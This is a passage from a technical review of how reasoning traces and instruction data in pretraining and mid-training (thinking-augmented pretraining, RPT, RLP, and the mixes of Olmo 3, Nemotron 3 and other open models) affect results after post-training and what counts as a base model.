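| C | 40% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

Model B starts furthest behind but catches up with A, while C never does. Reasoning data in pretraining would therefore have a lasting effect if it widened the range of problems a model can solve. If it only made correct answers more frequent, the advantage it gave would disappear with enough reinforcement learning. In practice B might still finish behind, because its low success rate slows its learning.

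If reinforcement learning can add ability, C might catch up as well. It would need to train on problems just beyond its current range, where some of its attempts succeed. But models with better pretraining may improve faster, as they did in the chess experiments, so the gap could widen for a long time before it closed.

Under either account, the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on the model's ability when that stage begins, regardless of whether that ability came from pretraining, mid-training or fine-tuning. A lead that survives reinforcement learning, such as the nearly 19-point gap between Akter and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models, is therefore weak evidence that the data had to come early. Measuring the fine-tuned baseline's pass@k with several hundred attempts per problem would show whether it resembled B or C.

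## Methods that make the model reason during pretraining

RLVR needs problems with checkable answers, which ordinary text rarely contains. One workaround is to have another model write explanations for existing documents. A more radical one is to have the model being trained write its own thoughts about a passage, and to use the passage's next words as the correct answer.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, give an example of text that needs such help. A sentence on a web page gives 890 as the largest whole number $n$ for which $n^3+100$ is a multiple of $n+10$. The number is correct but very hard to predict from the words before it, and the sentence includes none of the working. Dividing $n^3+100$ by $n+10$ leaves a remainder of −900, so $n+10$ must divide 900, and the largest possible $n$ is 890.

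### Explanations added to documents

Wang and colleagues prompt a reasoning model to imitate an expert thinking through a document. They append the trace to the document and train a model on both with the ordinary loss. The trace for the sentence containing 890 is 1,054 tokens long. It comes after the sentence, so it can't help the model predict 890 there, but it derives the number again in small steps that the model can learn.

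They pretrained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on plain text and one on text with traces by Qwen3-8B. The traces took up so much of the budget that the second model saw only about a third as many documents. Both then had the same fine-tuning on 350,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model:

| Benchmark | Stage | Plain text (%) | Text with traces (%) |
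|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | After pretraining | 19.2 | 50.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | After pretraining | 10.3 | 26.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | After fine-tuning | 29.0 | 59.8 |
| MATH-500 | After fine-tuning | 33.8 | 82.4 |
| AIME 2024 | After fine-tuning | 1.0 | 35.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, the only one of these tests used at both stages, the lead almost doubled. But about two thirds of the second model's training tokens came from a finished reasoning model, so the experiment also measures the effect of distillation (training on another model's outputs). A control model trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions to unrelated problems would help separate the two effects.

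A smaller experiment at least rules out extra text as the explanation. Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.8% on MATH-500 after fine-tuning alone, and the same when it was first trained on 40 billion tokens of plain text. When those 40 billion tokens included both text and traces, it scored 72.0%. Traces generated by a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked better on most tests than traces from a 7-billion-parameter one, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily produce more useful traces. The traces also don't have to be accurate throughout. One about a rare pheasant pigeon includes the false claim that pigeons are flightless.

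Wang and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

### Guessing the next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement pre-training (RPT), in which the model reads the start of a passage, writes a chain of thought and then predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the sentence about seven crates of bottles stops just before "168", a prediction of 168 gets a reward of 1 and a prediction of 148 gets 0. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and GRPO uses the rewards to update the model.

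Most tokens are too easy to predict to justify reasoning about them first, so Dong and colleagues used a small model to find positions where the next token was uncertain, and trained only on those. The training text was OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition math problems with solutions. On the hardest positions, the trained model predicted 23.8% of tokens correctly after reasoning, compared with 20.4% for the starting model without reasoning.

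They then gave three models the same reinforcement learning on 256 problems and tested them on 200 others:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| Starting model with ordinary next-token training on OmniMATH | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| Starting model with RPT | 56.3 | 58.3 |

RPT led the starting model by 5.1 points before post-training and 5.6 points after. The 5.6-point lead amounts to about 11 of the 200 test questions.

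The comparison that gives RPT a 45-point lead over ordinary training is probably unfair. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned to write long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Competition solutions are short and polished, without the false starts and checks found in such traces. Ordinary training on these solutions pulls the model towards their style and can destroy the habit of writing long traces that produced its high score. RPT preserves this habit because it rewards the model's own long reasoning.

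In a normal training run, next-token prediction comes first, so there is no such habit to lose. The drop from 51.2% to 10.7% is therefore evidence of forgetting, but only weak evidence about which method would build a better model from a base checkpoint. A fairer test would start both methods from a base model and then apply the same fine-tuning on traces to both.

*LoopRPT* applies a similar reward to looped language models, which run the same layers several times, and focuses on hard tokens. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) argues that such rewards have a more basic problem, because a passage often has many valid continuations, and a model that predicted "of them" instead of "168" would get no reward.

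### Rewarding a better prediction

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a graded reward instead. Their method picks one token at random in each document. The model reads the text before it and writes 16 thoughts, each up to 2,048 tokens long. The reward for a thought $c$ is

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The first term is the log-probability that the model gives the real next token after the thought. The second is the log-probability that a slowly updated copy of the model, $\bar p$, gives the same token based on the same text without the thought. After each training step, the copy's parameters become a weighted average of their old values (99.9%) and the current model's values (0.1%).

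RLP then compares each reward with the average for the group of $G$ thoughts:

$$A_i=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Suppose the next token is "168", the copy gives it a probability of 0.05, and the model writes just four thoughts:

| Thought | Probability of "168" afterwards | Reward | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies 7 by 24 correctly | 0.80 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Notes that a total should follow | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
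| Discusses the cellar | 0.05 | 0 | −0.62 |
| Multiplies and gets 148 | 0.01 | −1.61 | −2.76 |

Training makes the first two thoughts more likely and the last two less likely. It changes only the probabilities of the thought tokens, with no ordinary next-token loss. RPT would usually give the first thought a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the second would get no reward for being partly helpful.

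Even if all the thoughts make the prediction worse, the least harmful one gets a positive weight. This is sound because moving probability towards it raises the expected reward. In a worked example from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, four thoughts have rewards of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3, and one update raises the expected reward from −0.550 to −0.528.

Averaged over possible next tokens, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss from the thought. A thought can therefore increase its average reward by making several plausible continuations more likely. This weakens the objection about valid alternatives, although each update still uses only the continuation in the text.

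### RLP at matched compute

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP on 170 million tokens of reasoning questions and answers, which raised its average score on mathematics and science from 34.2 to 43.4. Ordinary training on the same tokens raised it to 35.0, and ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, which they estimate took equal compute, raised it to 38.0. RLP on academic papers raised it to 41.7, so the method doesn't need text in question-and-answer form.

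The baseline may have been weaker than necessary. Ordinary training used a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the same as RLP's. That is a common rate for reinforcement learning but very low for next-token training, and Wang and colleagues used a rate 30 to 60 times as high in mid-training. The 170-million-token baseline also had fewer than 30 updates, because each batch contained 6 million tokens.

RLP also trains the model to write a thought before continuing, which helps on any test that requires worked answers. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited thoughts to 64 tokens during training, the average score fell to 11.5, compared with 34.0 for the model without RLP. The method evidently changes how a model answers as well as what it can work out, so scores taken after post-training are more informative.

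The RLP paper also compares RLP with RPT, starting both from the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model. When trained on the same text, RLP averaged 43.4 and RPT averaged 41.7. At matched compute, RLP averaged 42.9 and RPT averaged 35.7. Neither model went through post-training. RPT's average of 41.7 on the same text is some evidence that it can help a model that isn't already a distilled reasoner.

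### What remained after post-training

For the main test, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained on 1 billion tokens of a general pretraining mix. They then gave every model the same fine-tuning on OpenThoughts and the same reinforcement learning on MATH problems. The published mathematics averages for this test divide the sum of five scores by six, so these are recalculated:

| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Mathematics before | Science before | Mathematics after | Science after |
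|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further pretraining | 29.2 | 34.5 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Ordinary training on the same tokens | 36.9 | 32.0 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| RLP | 38.1 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 45.7 |

RLP's lead over ordinary training halved after post-training in the published overall average, from 5.2 to 2.6 points, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe its gains as compounding with post-training. The lead grew slightly in mathematics, from 1.2 to 1.7 points, but fell in science from 7.7 to 3.0. This baseline was trained on the same number of tokens as RLP but with much less compute. The stronger 6-billion-token baseline was not post-trained, so the lead that would remain at equal compute is unknown.

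The lead shrank far more in a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model, from 18.5 points to 2.8. RLP on 250 million tokens, starting from a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, gave an average score of 61.3, compared with 42.8 for the version trained normally to 20 trillion. After identical post-training, the averages were 68.1 and 65.3.

Much of RLP's original lead probably came from being readier to answer questions. The normally trained model scored only 54% on MMLU, less than Akter and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter baseline after 1 trillion tokens. The remaining lead also depends on the method of selecting tokens. On the science tests, RLP was 5.6 points ahead when the most probable token was always used, but 2.0 points behind when Hatamizadeh and colleagues sampled four answers and averaged the scores.

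### Written thoughts, then reinforcement learning

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) combines written traces with rewards. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, inserts thoughts into web pages and mathematical text, and a smaller model trains on the result with the ordinary loss. The smaller model then reads part of a passage and writes its own thought and continuation. The larger model judges whether the continuation matches the original well enough, and it can accept wording that an exact token match would reject.

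Tan and colleagues then gave several versions of Llama-3-8B the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. These are averages over five benchmarks:

| Mid-training | Tokens | Before final reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Plain text | 10.5 billion | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Text with written thoughts | 10.5 billion | 22.2 | 34.8 |
| Written thoughts, then reinforcement learning on text | 11 billion | 33.9 | 38.4 |

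The advantage of training on written thoughts over plain text grew from 12 points to 18. The additional gain from reinforcement learning on text shrank from 12 points to under 4, much as RLP's lead did. This is probably because the early and late rounds of reinforcement learning teach some of the same things, such as thinking before answering, while written thoughts supply methods the model would rarely find by itself. As before, a much stronger model wrote the thoughts.

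Stronger starting models seem to gain less. On Qwen3-8B, training on text with thoughts lowered the average score (recalculated from the individual scores) from 59.0 to 42.9, and reinforcement learning on text brought it back to 59.5. Wang and colleagues also saw smaller gains for Qwen models than for Llama, and suggest that Qwen's pretraining already contained more reasoning.

### Earlier data in reinforcement learning

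Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, work in the opposite direction and carry earlier data into reinforcement learning. They use one weighted next-token loss from start to finish:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\log p_\theta(z_\ell\mid z_{<\ell})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens outside prompts. Tokens of ordinary text have a weight of 1. In reinforcement learning, prompts and wrong answers have a weight of 0, and each correct answer has a weight of one over the success rate for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each counts 4 times, and if only one is right, it counts 16 times. Since every source uses the same loss, the stages can overlap, and a batch can contain both fixed text and the model's own answers.

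Song and colleagues tested this with 124-million-parameter models, 20 billion tokens of pretraining text and 510 million tokens of worked logic puzzles. In the usual staged approach, they trained the models on the puzzles between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the mixed approach, they added the puzzles to the last fifth of pretraining and, in most runs, to reinforcement learning.

After reinforcement learning, the best mixed models outperformed the best staged model, including on puzzles larger than any in training. The comparison favours mixing because it takes the best of 30 mixed settings but the best of only six staged ones. The result is still notable because the staged model was ahead before reinforcement learning, solving 1.9% of the main test puzzles compared with 1.3% for the best mixed model.

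Keeping ordinary pretraining text in the reinforcement-learning batches reduced forgetting but usually weakened the reasoning that reinforcement learning was supposed to improve. Song and colleagues compared eight pairs of runs, with and without about one token of this text for every ten tokens of puzzle solutions. Adding the text lowered loss on held-out pretraining text in all eight pairs, in one case from 2.613 to 2.546. It raised the average on five general benchmarks in seven pairs, but always by less than 0.7 points. Reasoning accuracy and pass@16 fell in most comparisons.

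When Song and colleagues mixed up to 5% mid-training data into reinforcement learning on mathematics for 760-million-parameter models, accuracy fell slightly in mathematics and also fell in coding. But after they next trained the models on coding problems, every model that had kept some mid-training data had higher coding accuracy than the staged model.

### The cost of a token

Training a model with $N$ parameters on one token takes about $6N$ operations, and generating a token takes about $2N$. Song and colleagues therefore count $8N$ for a token that the model writes and then trains on. Relative to ordinary training on one token, the methods cost roughly:

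| Method | Cost counted per | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text or finished reasoning data | Token of training data | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning in Song and colleagues' study | Token processed | 1.3 |
| Thinking-augmented pretraining | Token of original text | 3, or 4 with the writing of traces |
| RLP | Token of original text | 35 to 48 |
| RLP | Rewarded token | Up to 79,000 |
| RPT | Rewarded token | Up to 87,000 |

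The figures for thinking-augmented pretraining are based on two trace tokens per text token and a trace-writing model as large as the one being trained. Generation is slower in practice than the operation count suggests. Wang and colleagues spent about 20,000 A100 GPU-hours generating traces for 100 billion training tokens, while training an 8-billion-parameter model on them took about 5,400 hours on faster chips. Developers can reuse the traces, like any finished reasoning data, to train other models, whereas RLP and RPT have to generate new thoughts for each model.

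The lower figure for RLP comes from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who consider it favorable to the baseline because generating a token takes only a third as much compute as training on one. But RLP also trains on the thoughts it generates, and counting both at the maximum thought length gives a figure of about 48. They report that an RLP step takes only 2.25 times as long as a fine-tuning step, but that comparison is by number of examples, and examples can differ greatly in length.

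RLP uses one token per document and RPT filters out easy tokens because thinking before every token would take far too much compute for a corpus of trillions of tokens. RLP makes more sense for a developer who has spare compute but little good text. Other developers could use the same compute to generate reasoning traces and train on them, but none of these studies compares the two approaches after identical post-training.

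## What released base models are trained on

Reasoning data is easy to reuse once it exists, and many developers now train on it before they release a model as "base". In recent reports that give amounts, the total ranges from about 3 billion tokens to about 4 trillion. The reports rarely include tests of whether the benefit lasts through post-training.

Developers were adding instruction data to pretraining before the main experiments on the practice. In 2024 the developers of MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models, mixed fine-tuning data into the last phase of pretraining, while the learning rate was falling. After fine-tuning, the model beat one trained only on ordinary pretraining data in that phase. OLMo 2, released later that year, had 17 billion tokens of FLAN instructions in its mid-training collection, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Nvidia's *Nemotron-H* (2025) lists "synthetic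 SFT-style data" as one of seven categories of pretraining text, alongside mathematics and code.

### Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues published every source in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. The sources fall into these groups:

| Type of data | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.4 | 32% |
| Code | 20.0 | 20% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 | 19% |
| Short questions and answers | 13.9 | 14% |
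| Reasoning traces | 8.3 | 8% |
| Instructions | 6.1 | 6% |

Instructions and traces make up 14.4% of this stage, but only about 0.2% of all the text the 7-billion-parameter model trained on. Counting the short questions and answers raises the share of the stage to 28%. The 28% still excludes the solved problems in the mathematics data. For example, the team generated 100 new problems, with Python solutions, from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH.

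FLAN supplies 5 billion tokens of the instructions, and Tülu 3's fine-tuning data supplies the rest. Almost 90% of the trace tokens come from existing datasets, some of them lightly rewritten. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote the rest, for tasks such as debugging a program or working back from an answer to the original problem. The team chose these tasks partly because Gandhi and colleagues had linked such reasoning to better results in reinforcement learning. The stage that extends the context window took two thirds of its tokens from the mid-training mix, so it added roughly 5 billion more tokens of instructions and traces.

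Ettinger and colleagues also tested how to format the Tülu 3 conversations. A model trained with blank lines between messages scored 49.4% on GSM8K. The score was 46.0% with a chat template written in ordinary text and 0 with the template's special markers. Those markers had not appeared in pretraining, and the model trained with them put them in its answers, most of which the scoring program couldn't parse.

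To measure the effect of the data itself, they trained on an earlier version of the mix with and without instructions and traces, keeping the total at 100 billion tokens. Including this data raised the average base score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Every other group of tests improved less.

They also fine-tuned models trained on three successive versions of the mix:

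| Version of the mix | Average before fine-tuning | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49.7 | 35.2 |
| Third | 50.7 | 35.3 |
| Fifth | 53.1 | 37.3 |

The improvement from the third version to the fifth mostly carried over to the fine-tuned models, while the improvement from the first to the third almost disappeared, though the two averages use different tests. The versions also differed in many data sources at once. Because the published comparison with and without instructions and reasoning traces covers only models before fine-tuning, it is unclear whether the benefit of that data lasted.

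### Nemotron 3 and its reasoning questions

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with about 30 billion parameters, on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists general, scientific and programming "SFT-style" data among the categories of pretraining text and shows each category's share in a chart. The paper describes one synthetic dataset, Reasoning Question-Answer (RQA), in more detail. Nvidia designed RQA with Akter and colleagues' findings in mind.

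Nvidia began with about 14 million advanced scientific documents from the web and sampled them in rotation across subjects, because medicine and health would otherwise have dominated. A large reasoning model, Qwen3-235B, read a passage of up to 4,096 characters and wrote a graduate-level question inspired by it. The same model then answered the question without seeing the passage.

In *Graduate-Level Science Reasoning Data with NeMo Data Designer*, Corneil and Tramel say they separated writing the questions from answering them because whoever wrote a question may explain the answer poorly, whereas a model seeing the question for the first time has to try ideas and backtrack. Each example consists of the question, the reasoning trace and the answer as plain text, separated by blank lines. Nvidia applies its chat template only to the later fine-tuning data.

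The dataset has 4.3 million examples and about 31.7 billion tokens, so one pass over it is about 0.1% of Nemotron 3 Nano's pretraining. The average example is about 7,400 tokens long. The stated limit for a trace and answer is 8,192 characters, which is only about 2,000 tokens of English, so the limit was probably 8,192 tokens.

To test RQA, Corneil and Tramel continued pretraining an older 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model and replaced some of its high-quality web text:

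| Data mix | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | GSM8K | HumanEval+ (code) | MBPP+ (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without RQA | 43.4 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 42.7 | 53.3 |
| 4% RQA | 44.3 | 73.4 | 82.8 | 47.2 | 54.8 |
| 8% RQA | 45.8 | 73.4 | 84.8 | 45.6 | 53.8 |

The gains in mathematics and code are notable because the seed passages were scientific, but the gains are small. The 2.4-point gain on MATH-500 is 12 problems, and the 4.5-point gain on HumanEval+ is about seven. The 8% mix drew on twice as many seed passages as the 4% mix, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a larger share. Corneil and Tramel report no results after post-training.

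Nvidia continued the practice in its larger models. Both *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) cite Akter and colleagues as a reason to include such data. For Ultra, Nvidia also generated new questions modelled on the training sections of public benchmarks. In a test with 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining, adding these questions raised the GPQA score from 30.8 to 41.9 but the MMLU-Pro score only from 64.8 to 66.6. Some of the GPQA gain may come from familiarity with the question format.

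### Amounts in other open models

Other developers have reused Nvidia's datasets. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which has the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Nano. Soofi S's pretraining mix includes published post-training collections on subjects such as finance, safety and software engineering.

These shares can be uncertain because they depend on how the data is categorized. One summary of their second phase gives 8.5% fine-tuning data and 11.8% reasoning data, but token counts elsewhere imply about 15% and 6% for the same phase. The combined share is about 20% either way, so the difference seems to come from counting some scientific fine-tuning data as reasoning. The reasoning category also includes text that isn't reasoning traces, such as rewritten Wikipedia articles.

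*K2-Horizon* reports that reasoning traces make up nearly 17% of the pretraining corpus. The model's developers removed the chat markers from each trace and joined the problem, reasoning and answer into a plain document. They did not check most solutions for correctness, arguing that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens and that discarding it would reduce variety. They did remove unfinished solutions and repetitive loops.

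The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes a model whose mid-training used documents that each contained two to five solutions to the same problem. The report gives the share of reasoning data as 64%, but its token counts, 850 billion out of 1,150 billion, imply 74%. All the stated percentages fit if 850 billion is the total for the stage and about 545 billion of those tokens are reasoning data. In either case, synthetic solutions make up only about half of the reasoning category.

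Apertus 1.5 is at the other extreme. This Swiss model family learned to process images and sound through continued pretraining. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, added about 3 billion tokens of fine-tuning data during the final drop in the learning rate. They computed the loss only on the assistant's tokens, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Stage | Data counted | Share of stage | Approximate tokens |
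|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | First phase of pretraining | Fine-tuning and reasoning data | 14% | 2.8 trillion |
| Soofi S | Second phase of pretraining | Fine-tuning and reasoning data | 20% | 1.3 trillion |
| K2-Horizon, 3.7 to 36 billion parameters | Pretraining | Reasoning traces | Nearly 17% | 3.7 trillion |
| Solar Open | Mid-training | All reasoning data | 64% or 74% | 545 or 850 billion |
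| Nemotron 3 Nano | Pretraining | RQA only, one pass | 0.1% | 32 billion |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | Mid-training | Instructions and traces | 14% | 14 billion |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | End of continued pretraining | Fine-tuning data | 1.2% of text | 3 billion |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since each developer counts something different. Even so, the differences are too large to come from definitions alone.

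Planned shares can also be misleading. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes VECTRAYX-600M, a small Spanish-language model whose developers set the weight of instruction data at 10%. Only about 0.1% of its training tokens were instructions.

There is also no obvious best share to copy. The K2-Horizon team found that mathematics and fine-tuning-style data help small models quickly, but the gains then level off, while web text becomes more useful as models grow. Their scaling estimates suggested that the best of three candidate mixes at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst at 32 billion. But the predicted difference between the best and worst mixes was only about two points, and the team gained more from adding new and varied data than from adjusting shares.

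### Undisclosed data and chatbot text on the web

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models, don't disclose how much instruction or reasoning data they used in pretraining those models, and haven't released the base versions. OpenAI also didn't release a base version of its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, so Nvidia had to leave it out of a comparison of base models. Alibaba has released many Qwen base models, but not their full training mixtures.

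A developer can also train on instruction data without meaning to. People post chatbot conversations on forums and blogs, students share homework questions with worked answers, and researchers upload fine-tuning datasets that others copy to ordinary web pages. A crawler can collect all of this as general text. DeepSeek reported in a 2025 *Nature* article on its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The company had not deliberately added synthetic data in the final phase of pretraining.

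Quality filters may increase the share of instruction-like text. Xu and colleagues used a classifier to select the top 10% of web documents in each language, and its examples of good text included multilingual instruction data. The classifier therefore probably favours pages that resemble questions and answers, though Xu and colleagues don't report measuring this.

Developers can avoid most chatbot text by using only pages collected before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they then miss more recent information. Older pages still contain questions and answers written by people. For example, the web collection for K2-Horizon includes Stack Exchange, a network of sites where people answer one another's questions.

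### Three definitions of a base model

There are at least three reasonable ways to define a base model:

- By procedure, it is a model that hasn't yet gone through post-training.
- By data, it is a model that hasn't trained on instruction-style text.
- By behaviour, it is a model that continues a text instead of answering it.

These definitions once picked out nearly the same models, but now they often disagree. For behaviour, the best available evidence is IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a minimum length. The scores below come from *K2-Horizon*:

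| Model | No post-training yet | No instruction-style data added | Continues text instead of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 after its first stage | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Olmo 3 Base | Yes | No | Unclear |
| K2-Horizon 7B after mid-training | Yes | No | No (IFEval 89.9) |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B after mid-training | Yes | No | Often (IFEval 43.1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B Base | Yes | Not disclosed | Mostly no (IFEval 80.4) |

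The procedural definition is the easiest to apply, and it matches how developers use the word. But it depends on where each developer decides that post-training begins. Droste and colleagues count their long-context stage as pretraining, although about 73% of its data pool was fine-tuning data. Xu and colleagues train on fine-tuning data with a masked loss, which would be supervised fine-tuning if it came a stage later. The order of the stages also varies. Ettinger and colleagues note that the GLM-4.5 model's context window was extended only after supervised fine-tuning.

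Nvidia distinguishes its fine-tuning data from its pretraining data by the chat template and a greater focus on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. K2-Horizon's mid-training already includes such tasks in a chat template. *ZGCM-1* (2026) similarly reports increasing the share of agentic data from 1.5% to 3.3% during mid-training. VECTRAYX-600M was trained on chat-formatted examples from the first step and had no later fine-tuning stage. By the procedural definition, it would remain a base model even if someone used it as an assistant.

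A definition based on training data is closer to what most researchers want to know, but almost no large model meets a strict version of it. Stack Exchange data alone would rule out many. A looser version could count only data that a developer added on purpose, but a model learns the same thing from a solved problem whether a developer chose it or a crawler found it. Outsiders also can't check the definition when the data is secret. The *K2-Horizon* comparison lists Qwen3.5-9B Base as not trained on chat or agentic data, but its IFEval score of 80.4 is hard to explain unless it trained on a good deal of similar text.

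A base model's ability to follow instructions can be tested without access to its training data, but that ability is a matter of degree. Before any post-training, K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model matched the post-trained Qwen3.5-9B on IFEval. The 0.9-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model had also trained on chat data, but it scored 43.1, only slightly above the 38.9 of a similar-sized Qwen base model and well below the 61.0 of that Qwen model's post-trained version. Training on chat data evidently doesn't guarantee that a small model will follow instructions.

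The prompt also affects behaviour. A few solved examples can make almost any base model answer the next question, and a change in formatting cut Olmo 3's GSM8K score from 49% to 0%. A behavioural definition would therefore need a standard prompt and an agreed cut-off.

### Whether to keep a clean base model

To measure what fine-tuning or reinforcement learning teaches, researchers need a base model that wasn't already trained on instruction or reasoning data. Comparing the scores of two base models is also misleading when they differ in their exposure to such data. Ettinger and colleagues warn that benchmark problems may be hidden in a model's mid-training data. Reinforcement learning can then appear to work even with spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right.

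The Olmo 3 team published all of the model's data and removed problems that overlap with that data from a separate set for reinforcement learning. This lets researchers check for leaked problems, but the model has still learned from other reasoning traces.

Synthetic traces may also pass on another model's style and mistakes, which matters to anyone who wants a base model to represent how people write. They can carry legal conditions too. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian model that used the Nemotron collection from Akter and colleagues' experiment, notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on that collection must meet requirements from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

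Developers have less reason to preserve the distinction, because few of their users need a model that only continues text. They judge a base model mainly by how it performs after post-training, which is why Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from their candidate mixes before choosing one. Droste and colleagues argue that early exposure makes the change to fine-tuning less abrupt. The K2-Horizon team expects a model that has seen more kinds of reasoning to be better prepared for reinforcement learning. If such data also raises base scores, as it did for Olmo 3, developers who leave it out get lower scores and little commercial benefit.

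Publishing intermediate checkpoints would serve both groups only if the developer adds instruction and reasoning data late. Researchers can use the Olmo 3 checkpoint from before mid-training, which was trained mostly on ordinary text. K2-Horizon's developers also released checkpoints from every stage, but they included reasoning traces in the corpus from the start of pretraining, so a comparable model without them would require a new pretraining run.

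## What a base model's reasoning score measures

A base model trained on instruction and reasoning data may score higher on a reasoning test because it reasons better, knows the question format, or has already seen the test problems. Of these, only better reasoning is likely to help much with unfamiliar problems.

Suppose a benchmark includes the question about seven crates of 24 bottles. A model that has learned to multiply can also handle nine crates of 26. A model that has only memorised the item may still answer 168 instead of 234. A model that has only learned the format will give a number rather than continue the story, but the number may be wrong.

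Three changes to a test help to tell these cases apart. The table shows what should happen to one model's lead over another:

| Change to the test | Lead from better reasoning | Lead from knowing the format | Lead from seen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give both models the same fine-tuning first | Remains, unless the fine-tuning teaches the same skill | Mostly disappears | Remains, and may grow |
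| Use new problems in the same format | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Show only the first part of each problem | Disappears | Disappears | Partly remains |

The best evidence of reasoning is a lead on new problems after the same fine-tuning.

### Older models that caught up

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. From late 2023, developers' reports began to mention instruction data and question-style text in pretraining, so they divided the models at November 2023. To allow for different training budgets, they fitted

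$$A=\alpha\max(0,\ \log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $c_e$ is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After this, the newer models' lead over the older ones was small and not statistically significant on either test. The researchers also fine-tuned some older models on this data and compared them with untouched copies. The fine-tuned models outscored the copies by a margin similar to the newer models' original lead, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed the difference.

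The format mattered a great deal on MMLU, which lists four options and asks for a letter. In a cloze test, the model sees only the question, and the scoring program picks the answer the model gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones on a cloze version of MMLU. On ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze scoring, a lead appeared only when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice. The questions were the same in both versions, so memorised items are unlikely to explain the lead.

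*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds a similar dependence on format during pretraining. The model studied became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. It could not reliably classify statements as true or false until a much later, long-context stage.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. The mathematics data contained 200 million tokens, enough to teach methods as well as format, so the older models' reasoning may have caught up too. That would support the catch-up hypothesis, at least for grade-school problems and for pretraining mixtures that predate the wide use of long reasoning traces. The result doesn't establish that the newer models led only because of format.

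### Later replications

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the same kind of fine-tuning made model rankings more consistent across related benchmarks. But Wang and Heckel found that the result depends on the fine-tuning data. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and the MATH-500 scores differed by more than 16 points.

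The proposed alternative is a short run of reinforcement learning. Training starts with one labelled example, which teaches the model the format. It then moves to the benchmark's own questions and rewards the model for matching its most common answer to each, so it never uses the benchmark's correct answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the choice of labelled example changed the MATH-500 score by less than a point.

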